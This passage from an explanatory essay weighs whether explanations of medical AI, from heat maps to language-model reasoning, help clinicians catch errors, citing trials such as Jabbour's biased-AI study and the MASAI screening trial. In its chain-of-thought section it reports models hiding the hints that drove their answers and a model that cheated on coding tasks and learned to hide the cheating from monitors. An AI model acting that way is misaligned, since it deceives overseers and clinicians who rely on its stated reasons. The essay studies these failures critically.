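*Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* shows how simple such an audit can be. The researchers averaged Grad-CAM maps over two batches of 200 X-rays and found that the colour lay mostly over the lungs, with no sign of shortcuts at the borders. This is some evidence against reliance on a marker that always appears in the same corner. But averaging would hide a shortcut that appears in only a few images or in a different place each time, and it could not reveal one based on sharpness.

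In the COVID-19 study, the fall in AUROC from 0.992 to 0.76 exposed the problem before the explanation tools did, and it would have been enough reason to keep the network out of hospitals. The tools helped to identify the causes, including the patient's position, a shortcut that could also work at the second set of hospitals. Edited X-rays confirmed that the network used these cues. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should require explainable AI before using such models. Their evidence supports requiring an audit of this kind, but it gives little reason to show doctors a heat map with every result.

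Finding a shortcut also doesn't remove it. A review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable COVID-19 models for medical images. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason and warns that more data doesn't necessarily help. If every infected patient comes from one source, 10,000 more images from it leave the shortcut intact. Researchers need X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals, taken and processed in the same way.

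People who use explanation methods mostly think well of them. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 26 of the 34 respondents said the methods had helped moderately or significantly, often with understanding data or finding faults in a model. But 15 also said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and people who found the methods useful may have been more likely to answer.

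A doctor with one doubtful X-ray is in a harder position than an auditor. Even if swapping the side marker made the network's output fall sharply, the patient might still have the disease, because a network can reach the right answer from the wrong evidence.

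## Whether explanations help clinicians catch a wrong AI

An explanation is useful to that doctor if it leads to a better diagnosis. Regulators have tended to assume that it does. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent enough for clinicians to review. The hope is that clinicians will reject bad advice when they see the bad reason given for it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023.

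### A trial with a deliberately biased AI

The trial involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly can't supply the blood with enough oxygen or clear it of carbon dioxide. Each description included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, the clinicians judged whether each of three possible causes was present: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

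Every clinician diagnosed two patients without AI. For six other patients, an AI scored each possible cause from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also see a Grad-CAM heat map whenever a score was above 50. The other 231 saw only the scores.

The scores came from a standard model for three of the six patients and from a model with a built-in fault for the other three. The trial's registration, which Syfrah reproduces, describes three versions of the faulty model. One always gave a high score for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, another did so for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was at least 30, and the third did so for COPD if the X-ray had been through a particular image filter. Each clinician saw only one version, and its scores for the other two causes were normal.

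| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard AI | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard AI with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased AI with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than the standard one raised it. Accuracy here counts all three diagnoses, so it may well have fallen by more than 11 points for the one diagnosis affected by the bias. According to The Hospitalist, most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. In other words, the added errors came mostly from clinicians following the AI in diagnosing diseases that patients didn't have.

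With the biased AI, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the 95% interval was −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore doesn't rule out that heat maps recovered more than half of the loss from the biased AI, or that they made it slightly worse. But heat maps also came with a gain of 1.5 points when clinicians used the standard AI. If clinicians had been using heat maps to detect errors, the gain should have been far larger with the biased AI.

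The researchers had expected the faults to be easy to spot. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the heat maps showed the biased model relying entirely on parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the patient's illness. For patients over 80, for example, the heat maps highlighted signs of low bone density. To catch the error, a clinician had to notice that the colour was over bone, work out that the model was responding to age, and conclude that its pneumonia score was worthless. Many had no reason to look for such an error, since 66.7% of participants didn't know an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The image filter would have been harder still to detect, since it presumably changed the whole X-ray, so the heat map had no particular area to highlight.

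The participants were fairly young (median age 34) and answered a web survey, with no real patient at risk. They also weren't radiologists, who might have understood the heat maps better.

### Specialists and heat maps

Specialists don't seem to gain much either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), describes a study by Jin and colleagues (2024) in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% with the answer and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and if every surgeon read every scan, it amounts to about seven of 875 readings. When the heat map led surgeons to change their minds, 31% of the changes were for the worse. The surgeons always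 saw the heat map last, though, after they had already answered twice, so they may have been reluctant to change their answers again.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of wrong advice directly in a larger experiment, collecting 2,760 decisions on mammograms from 92 radiologists. Heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect suggestions, even when the radiologists also saw numerical details. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a faulty heat-map method can't explain the result.

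More detailed explanations can make clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed AI help in diagnosing breast cancer, from a plain answer up to a map of the tumour with confidence scores. The clinicians found the more detailed versions harder to understand and made less accurate diagnoses with them, but their trust in the AI didn't change.

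### Where doctors look when the advice is dangerous

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 intensive care doctors looked while treating a mannequin in a simulated ward (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*). The doctors first chose doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a fictional AI's recommendations, some of which were unsafe, next to four explanations. After seeing these, they could change their doses.

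The doctors paid more attention to the AI screen when the advice was unsafe. Their eyes rested on it an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones, and most of the extra looking went to the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe scenarios and 75 times in safe ones, but in a study this small, that difference could be due to chance.

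The doctors' final noradrenaline doses were much further from the unsafe recommendations than from the safe ones (0.30 against 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute). They seem to have recognised a dangerous dose mainly from the number, because they already knew roughly what the dose should be. For fluid, the two distances were similar, at 155 and 171 millilitres an hour. Either the unsafe advice on fluid was less extreme or the doctors were more willing to follow it.

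Afterwards, the doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at each one. They gave the lowest rating, 1.4, to the explanation that showed examples from the AI's training data, even though they had looked at it more than at any other, allowing for its size on the screen.

### Explanations that were wrong on purpose

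An explanation might help clinicians whatever its content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving clinicians some explanations that made no sense.

Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients, first without help, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and a list of reasons for it. Their average error, measured against doses chosen by an expert panel, fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89. The improvement from adding reasons was not statistically significant, and some of it could have come from practice, since the patients were the same each time. Average confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 to 7.8 and then 8.5. The four senior clinicians also became more confident, although their accuracy barely changed.

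For ten patients, the researchers kept the AI's dose but shuffled the reasons without telling the clinicians, so that the effect of one factor appeared next to the name of another. The benefit of the AI shrank and sometimes became a loss, especially for junior clinicians. He and colleagues conclude that poor explanations can do harm, which is probably right, but the result is ambiguous. A junior clinician might have chosen a worse dose because they believed a nonsensical reason, or because they saw it was nonsense and rejected a good recommendation. The measure of benefit also combined accuracy with confidence, so some of the loss may have been a justified loss of confidence.

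A more serious problem with the genuine explanations is that, after doctors reviewed them, He and colleagues added constraints to the explanation method until its output agreed with medical knowledge. An early version showed a patient's rising blood sugar after a cut in insulin as having *lowered* the next recommended dose. No doctor would reason that way, so the team added a constraint to prevent it. The overlap between the explanations and the factors that experts considered most important rose from 58.6% to 80.6%.

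These constraints changed the explanations but not the model that chose the doses. If the model did respond to blood sugar in the wrong direction, the corrected explanation would hide the fault from doctors. The rule about asthma and pneumonia was useful because nobody had edited it to agree with medical knowledge.

### Marks on brain scans

The most encouraging experiment appeared first in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) and then in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced readers looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. They read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's answer, and with the answer plus marks on the scan. The AI was wrong in 20% of cases.

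Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports a main result of an odds ratio of 1.84 (1.49 to 2.28), which means that a reader who was right 80% of the time without AI would be right about 88% of the time with it. But this figure compares correct, annotated advice with no AI, so it combines the benefit of the AI's answer with the benefit of the annotations, and it leaves out the scans on which the AI was wrong.

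Better evidence for the marks is that they reduced under-reliance, which means ignoring the AI when it is right. Gaube and colleagues found that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance. This may be because the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong. Suppose a reader rejects 10% of the AI's correct answers and accepts 30% of its incorrect ones. Over 50 scans, the reader would make four errors from under-reliance and three from over-reliance, despite being much worse at spotting bad advice than at accepting good advice. *Calibrating Reliance*, which covers more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, also found that ignoring good advice was more common than following bad advice. AI advice raised their accuracy by only two percentage points.

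The marks probably helped because readers could check them. A small bleed is easy to miss but often easy to see once pointed out. A mark on a bleed shows the doctor evidence about the patient, whereas the heat maps in Jabbour's trial showed evidence about the model, which clinicians had to interpret before they could use it. Checking still took effort, and readers with correct, annotated advice were not significantly faster than readers without AI.

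### What 51 studies found

Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. Most were small, with a median of ten participants. The reviewers rated 31 at high risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and eight at low risk (which adds up to 52). These are the eight:

| Participants | Task | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 35 neurosurgeons | Grading brain tumours | Heat maps added no significant accuracy to the AI's answer |
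| 28 clinicians | Diagnosing breast cancer | More detailed explanations lowered accuracy |
| 45 emergency physicians | Reading chest X-rays for COVID-19 in routine care | AI with heat maps didn't change their diagnoses |
| 46 clinicians at six hospitals | Checking fetal ultrasound scans | Most rated explanations based on anatomy useful |
| 97 clinicians | Answering a survey on chest X-rays | They rated heat maps clear and trustworthy |
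| 31 geneticists | Identifying syndromes from faces | They were satisfied with the explanations |
| 27 ophthalmologists | Interpreting six types of AI output | They often understood less than they thought |
| 118 non-experts | Comparing types of explanation | They preferred altered images to heat maps |

Only the first three rows show effects on diagnoses, and explanations did not help in any of them. The favourable results are mostly opinions.

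The review doesn't include Jabbour's trial, which had 457 participants, compared with 861 across all 51 studies in the review. Adding it would have strengthened the case against heat maps.

Ud Din and colleagues are more hopeful about explanations based on examples, such as similar past cases or images altered until the AI's answer changes. This is plausible, because such explanations make a doctor compare alternatives. But the strongest study they cite is the one with 118 participants, who were not medical experts. The studies of doctors are small. Cabitza and colleagues (2024) found that 16 readers improved from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar cases. In a 2025 study by the same group, ten clinicians did better when they saw arguments both for and against a diagnosis. Both designs are worth testing in a trial as large as Jabbour's.

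### What clinicians and patients say they want

Clinicians generally like explanations. The table shows the results of the studies in the review that measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
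| Resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The row for trust counts any increase as an improvement, whether or not that trust was warranted. The row for decisions is also too favourable, because it counts the neurosurgeons' rise in accuracy from 82.5% to 88.5% as a success, although nearly all of it came from the AI's answer rather than its explanation. Regulators say they require explanations to protect clinicians from wrong advice, but only six studies directly tested whether explanations do this.

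Clinicians' preferences depend on the task. Five gastroenterologists preferred explanations based on medical concepts over heat maps. Ten radiologists who read prostate scans rated every heat-map method poorly, because the colour was often in the wrong place. Their criticism seems sound, but approval is harder to interpret, since clinicians may approve of an explanation just because it matches their own view.

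This research largely leaves out patients, and none of the 51 studies measured whether explanations improved patients' health. When the English citizens' juries had to choose between accuracy and explanations in a system for diagnosing strokes, most jurors chose accuracy. Clinicians liked explanations, but in these studies they rarely had to give up any accuracy to get them, so the two findings don't conflict.

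### Why seeing a reason rarely exposes an error

An explanation can make an AI more convincing even when the AI is wrong. Gallée and colleagues (2024) found that explanations increased six clinicians' confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. In a study by Bergomi and colleagues (2025), ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, even on cases chosen because the AI had got them wrong. Checking an explanation takes time, and an editorial published with Jabbour's trial warned that time pressure would probably make such errors worse in real hospitals.

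Even a clinician with plenty of time has to be able to tell a good reason from a bad one. How good they need to be at this depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose that explanations look wrong to a doctor in 60% of the cases where the AI is wrong and 10% of those where it is right, and that the doctor reverses the AI's yes-or-no answer whenever the explanation looks wrong. Over 1,000 patients, the results would be:

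| AI's accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers reversed | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 180 | 70 | 81.0% |
| 90% | 60 | 90 | 87.0% |
| 98% | 12 | 98 | 89.4% |

The doctor is equally good at judging explanations in all three rows, but improves on the weakest AI and makes the other two worse. In general, if the AI's accuracy is *a*, and its explanations look wrong in a share *w* of its errors and a share *c* of its correct answers, reversing the answer helps only when

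w × (1 − a) > c × a

With these numbers, that stops being true once the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. A doctor could do better by ordering another test instead of reversing the answer, but if the AI is very accurate, most of those tests would be for patients it had diagnosed correctly.

A superhuman system's explanations are also likely to be harder to judge. The intensive care doctors could recognise a dangerous dose because they knew what a sensible one looked like. If a system outperforms doctors because it uses signs they don't know about, some of its best reasons will look wrong to them, so *c* rises. Its remaining errors may also be on cases where the doctors wouldn't know the answer either, which would lower *w*. This is a prediction, because none of these experiments compared explanations from weaker and stronger systems.

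The prediction probably fails when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. A radiologist could confirm a bleed that only a superhuman system would have noticed, as long as the bleed is visible once marked. But if a system tells an ophthalmologist that an eye belongs to a man and shows a heat map of the optic disc, the ophthalmologist has no similar visible sign to check.

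## Language models that diagnose and give their reasons in words

A language model can give its reasons in sentences, so a doctor doesn't have to guess what a patch of colour means. Some systems built on language models also diagnose difficult cases much better than general physicians. In October 2026, Microsoft published a test of one of them, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in *Science*. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), the test used 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 records of emergency department admissions.

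The researchers turned each case into an exercise that began with little information about the patient, and the AI or the doctor had to ask questions and order tests to learn more. One AI program answered from the original record, and another compared the final diagnosis with the documented one. Earlier tests of medical AI mostly used multiple-choice questions. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, said in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

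MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the published cases, while general physicians, who could use textbooks and the internet, averaged 36.1%. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and general physicians averaged 46.8%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians scored 22% on the published cases without textbooks or the internet.

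DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a procedure that makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another picks up to three tests per round. A third argues against whichever diagnosis the others favour, a fourth watches the cost, and a fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions. One patient had been falling for months, had weak legs, bruised easily, and was losing teeth from bleeding gums. The language model GPT-5, working alone, ordered a series of tests for nerve disease and missed the cause. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test for scurvy, which confirmed the diagnosis.

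Any doctor can follow that reasoning. If the system is as good as its scores suggest, and the reasons it writes are the ones that led to its diagnosis, Hinton's patient no longer has to choose between a better cure rate and an explanation.

### What the scores leave out

Microsoft compared MAI-DxO with individual generalists, but a patient whose case is unusual enough to appear in *The New England Journal of Medicine* would normally see specialists, often several. The study included no specialist teams, so it doesn't establish that the system is superhuman. The choice of comparison group can matter. A different AI model, described in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026), did better than less experienced clinicians but worse than expert dermatologists.

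The answers to the published cases were also published, so the underlying model may have been trained on some of them. The emergency records are a partial check on this. MAI-DxO did almost as well on them, though its lead over the physicians shrank from 47 points to 34, mainly because the physicians did better. Both sets used written records, so nobody had to notice that a patient looked ill or get a clear history from someone confused and in pain. The study also didn't measure treatment or patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

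A Harvard team gave OpenAI's o1, an older model, emergency records exactly as the hospital had stored them. At triage, when staff had the least information, o1 named the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50% for two physicians, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*.

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) covers ordinary primary care and includes treatment. It compares physicians with four general-purpose models and Doctorina, a system for clinical use. The first two columns are scores out of 100 on 149 cases, and the last is the share of 150 cases rated poor or very poor.

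| | Choosing tests | Initial treatment | Poor or very poor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus | 90.3 | 86.6 | 4.7% |
| Doctorina | 89.4 | 83.7 | 5.3% |
| Kimi | 86.4 | 82.4 | 5.3% |
| GPT | 80.5 | 73.2 | 6.7% |
| Gemini | 72.1 | 62.9 | 14.0% |
| Physicians | 66.9 | 61.2 | 20.7% |

The scoring scale was exploratory, and Gemini's lead over the physicians on treatment is too small to mean much. But the best models led by more than 20 points on both measures, which would be hard to attribute to the scale.

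A differential diagnosis is the list of diseases that could explain a patient's findings, which a doctor then narrows down. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study by Arya Rao and colleagues at Harvard, in which language models were highly accurate at the final diagnosis but worse at producing this list. A doctor who couldn't think of the alternatives would seldom get the final diagnosis right. If a model can get it right without listing the alternatives well, perhaps it doesn't use the list to reach its answer, even when it writes one out.

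### Why the written reasons may not be the real ones

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, including case reports where doctors justify their diagnoses. They then reward it for correct answers and for responses that people rate highly. At neither stage do they compare the reasons the model writes with the calculation that produced its answer.

Suppose a patient has a fever, a new heart murmur and dark streaks under the fingernails, and the notes mention that he injects drugs. The correct diagnosis is an infection of the heart valves. A model might reach this diagnosis from the drug use alone, because the infection and drug use often appear together in its training text, and then write the textbook argument based on the murmur and the fingernails. The model would earn the full reward because its answer is right and its argument is good.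 Similarly, the people in Polanyi's shock experiment anticipated the shocks correctly but named the wrong syllables.

An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. A chain of thought, which the model writes before answering, can affect the result because the model takes each word it has written as input for the next. But the model's internal calculation may favour one diagnosis so strongly from the start that it would give the same answer whatever reasoning it wrote.

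Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025) describes a possible failure in which an AI gives a clinically appropriate explanation for every patient, but its recommendations overall depend on patients' insurance or postcode. Suppose it recommends a scan for 60% of well-insured patients and 45% of other patients with the same symptoms. Many of these cases are borderline, so the AI could give a reasonable explanation for each decision. The hospital would find the problem only by comparing the rates for the two groups.

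### Testing the reasons with a hint

Researchers can test whether a model leaves out something that affected its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), and the usual version works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to another answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks it is C.
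3. Keep the cases where the model switches to C. Only the hint has changed, so it probably caused the switch.
4. Read the chain of thought. If it argues for C from the facts of the question and never mentions the professor, it has left out what made the difference.

Some switches happen by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently when asked again. Suppose the hint favours C, and out of 100 answers of B, 30 switch to C and four switch to A or D. That is about two chance switches per option, so the hint probably caused about 28 of the 30 switches to C.

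Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) corrected for this, using six kinds of hint on questions about general knowledge and science. Some hints were innocent, like the professor's opinion. Others involved misconduct, such as a message saying that somebody had obtained the answer without authorisation. The table shows how often the chain of thought acknowledged the hint when the model had used it.

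| Model | All hints | Hints involving misconduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 20% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% | 29% |

The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Both models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Further training that rewarded Claude for correct answers made its reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

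Both models are now far behind the best ones, and none of the questions concerned a real patient, so these rates can't be applied to MAI-DxO. A hospital could run the same test on its own system by adding a referral letter that suggests migraine to the records of patients whose headaches have other causes, then checking how often the diagnosis changes and whether the reasoning mentions the letter. A doctor may reasonably give weight to a colleague's opinion. But if the letter influenced the diagnosis and the written reasons cite only the symptoms, the patient's doctor will think that two independent assessments agree when there was only one.

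Like the tests for shortcuts on X-rays, this test catches only what researchers thought to look for. A model's explanations might always mention referral letters but still leave out a patient's postcode, even if it affected the diagnosis. An omission also doesn't mean that the rest of the reasoning had no effect, since the model may have used both the symptoms and the hint.

### When a model has to write out its steps

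Written reasoning is a better guide to how a model reached its answer when the model can't solve the problem without it. A typical language model puts each word through a fixed number of layers of calculation, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it writes the next word. To go further, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, much as a person does long multiplication on paper. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tasks that require written reasoning from those where a model writes it out only because it tends to. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital apply the distinction to medicine, calling the two cases "necessity-based" and "propensity-based" transparency.

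A model may well need to write out its reasoning to solve a hard differential diagnosis. Suppose five diseases could explain a patient's twelve findings, and each new test result rules out one disease and makes another more likely. A model that can't do all of this within its layers has to keep track of the candidates in writing. If it writes that a normal scan has ruled out a tumour, that sentence is probably part of how it reaches the answer. But a model that accepts images can recognise an obvious fracture on an X-ray without writing anything, so a paragraph about the broken outline of the bone may be only a habit from training.

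This helps explain Anthropic's low rates, because copying a professor's answer requires no reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to work through several steps to use a hint, its chain of thought nearly always showed that it was using it.

Researchers can also test directly whether the written reasoning affects the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the final answer changed. The effect varied widely by task. In the scurvy case, someone could replace "stomach bypass" with "appendix removal" in the model's notes and let it continue. If it still diagnosed scurvy with the same confidence, the bypass probably mattered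 less than it appears to in the notes.

Even written reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer can be incomplete. MAI-DxO may have reached scurvy in a single step, by recognising a familiar combination of findings, and the only trace of that step would be the word "scurvy". The tests it ordered are more reliable evidence because, whether or not the model's stated reasons were true, the exercise recorded that it requested a vitamin C level, when it did so and what information it already had.

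A later model might need no written notes to make a diagnosis that takes today's model two pages. Massachusetts General Hospital also warns that future systems may reason in internal numbers that are never turned into words. If so, the written reasons would become less informative as the systems improved, even if they read just as well. The result would be the same as in Olah's conjecture but for a different reason, since the model's concepts could be ordinary and its reasoning still hidden.

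### Reasons a doctor can check

A stated reason can serve as evidence of how the model decided, or as an argument for the diagnosis. All the tests above concern the first use. What happened inside the model doesn't matter for the second. Suppose a model says a patient has scurvy, and gives as its reasons a stomach bypass, a poor diet and bleeding gums. A doctor can look for the bypass in the chart, ask whether the patient eats fruit, look up whether the operation can cause vitamin deficiencies, and order a blood test for vitamin C. If these checks support the explanation, the diagnosis is well supported, even if the model recognised the case only because the published report was in its training data.

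Mathematicians already treat AI results this way. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the same day, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and put it into more familiar terms. They didn't need to know how the model had found the proof, because a proof's correctness depends only on its steps.

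A medical argument is weaker than a proof because its facts can all be true and its diagnosis still wrong. How much an argument supports a diagnosis depends on how often the system could produce an equally good one for the wrong disease. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and its reasons sound convincing for 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A convincing argument raises the chance that the diagnosis is right only to about 83%. If a doctor checks the stated facts and finds them accurate for 95% of the right answers but only 20% of the wrong ones, an argument that passes this check raises the chance to 95%. Nearly all of the benefit comes from checking the facts, which a language model's fluent writing makes it tempting to skip.

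Park wants AI systems that make consequential decisions to state their most important claims in a form that a computer can check. For a diagnosis, this might mean linking each claim about the patient to an entry in the record, so that software could confirm that the potassium level was 6.1 on Tuesday. That would catch invented facts, but Park acknowledges that even a valid proof can start from false premises. A supposed proof can also pass a check without proving its claim. When one team had an automated system translate the Erdős result for a proof-checking program, the system filled gaps with placeholders that the program accepted.

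Bad reasons for right answers are a common problem in medicine too. In *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (2024), Jin and colleagues tested GPT-4 Vision, an early model that could read images, on picture quizzes from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. It chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for physicians, but 35.5% of its right answers came with flawed reasons, most often a mistake about what the image showed. A doctor who rejected every answer with a flawed reason would have thrown out about 29 correct answers for every 100 questions. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a flawed explanation is still a much better reason to recheck a diagnosis than to reject it.

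Omissions are harder to catch than errors. A system might support a diagnosis of pneumonia with three real findings, a cough, a crackle in the left lung and a shadow on the X-ray, but leave out a normal temperature and a recent history of heart failure. Checking the three findings would not reveal the two missing facts. To find them, the doctor has to read the rest of the chart or ask for the best case against the diagnosis. One of MAI-DxO's roles is to argue against the diagnosis, which should help, but the same model plays every role and may overlook the same things in all of them.

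Doctors also can't check an AI's reasons when they have no knowledge to check them against, as when a model identifies a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. They can check the scurvy argument because it uses textbook medical knowledge to connect facts that any doctor can verify. MAI-DxO's advantage in that case was finding the connection. Much of language models' advantage in diagnosis may be of this kind, because they learned medicine from what people wrote. When it is, a system can outperform the doctors it advises and still give them reasons they can judge.

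A sound argument for each diagnosis would not protect patients from the insurance problem, though. Someone auditing a system for bias needs to know what caused its decisions, so an unfaithful reason is useless to them even if it is medically sound.

### What it costs to make reasoning easier to follow

OpenAI has measured how much performance a model loses when its training also rewards clarity. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained models to solve primary-school maths problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became harder to follow, and people checking them under a time limit made nearly twice as many mistakes.

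The researchers then added a much smaller model as a checker. They rewarded the large model for solutions that were correct and that the checker accepted. They also trained it to write wrong solutions that the checker would accept, and used these to train the checker to catch such errors. Over several rounds, people got better at judging the solutions written to be correct, but the large model gained only about half as much accuracy as it had when rewarded for correctness alone. The researchers call this loss a "legibility tax".

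That substantial loss is much larger than the one Madsen and colleagues found when they built labelled concepts into language models. But it comes from one method on easy maths problems, where the shortest route to the answer may be a few cryptic lines. In diagnosis, writing more can help. MAI-DxO makes a model write out its candidate diagnoses, doubts and objections, and in the scurvy case this led to the answer that GPT-5 had missed on its own. A hospital might therefore lose no performance by having the system write out reasoning it needs anyway, but lose some by making that reasoning simple enough to check in two minutes.

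Reasoning can also become easier to read but less faithful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to. When they penalised it for such thoughts, it learned to keep cheating without writing about it. If a company rewarded chains of thought for looking like good medical reasoning, its model might likewise keep using a shortcut, such as the patient's postcode, but stop mentioning it. It would be safer to train only the explanation that doctors see and leave the chain of thought alone, so that auditors can still learn something from it.

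## Breast screening adopted on trial results without an explanation of each reading

The AI that Swedish radiologists tested in breast screening gives no reasons for its readings, so there are none to check for soundness or faithfulness. The case for using it rests on a randomised trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). Radiologists with the AI found a larger share of cancers than those without it, raised no more false alarms and had less reading to do.

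Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to breast screening every 18 to 24 months, and two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI support and 52,872 to the usual double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

### What the radiologist sees

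The software was Transpara 1.7.0, made by ScreenPoint Medical. Its networks search each image for specks of calcium and abnormal soft tissue. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study of almost the same version, describes how the software highlights suspicious regions and scores each from 1 to 100.

The most suspicious region determines the whole examination's score, from 1 to 10. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, the makers calibrated the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations get each score. A 10 therefore means that a mammogram is among the most suspicious tenth, not that the woman probably has cancer. Radiologists in the trial found cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women. About 100 of those 1,000 would score 10, so even if all six women with cancer were among them, nobody would have found cancer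 in the other 94 or so.

Like a heat map, a mark doesn't show what the network detected. But the radiologist can examine the marked spot and judge whether it looks like cancer, much as readers did with bleeds marked on brain scans.

The score also determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, with one for scores of 1 to 9 and two for a score of 10. If a tenth of examinations score 10, each woman's mammogram gets 1.1 readings on average instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. The reduction in the trial's interim analysis was 44%.

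This sorting is the least explained part of the system. A mammogram that scores 4 gets one reader instead of two, and the software leaves no mark for that reader to check because it has found nothing very suspicious. A useful explanation would have to show that the software had overlooked nothing, and it is hard to imagine how it could do so.

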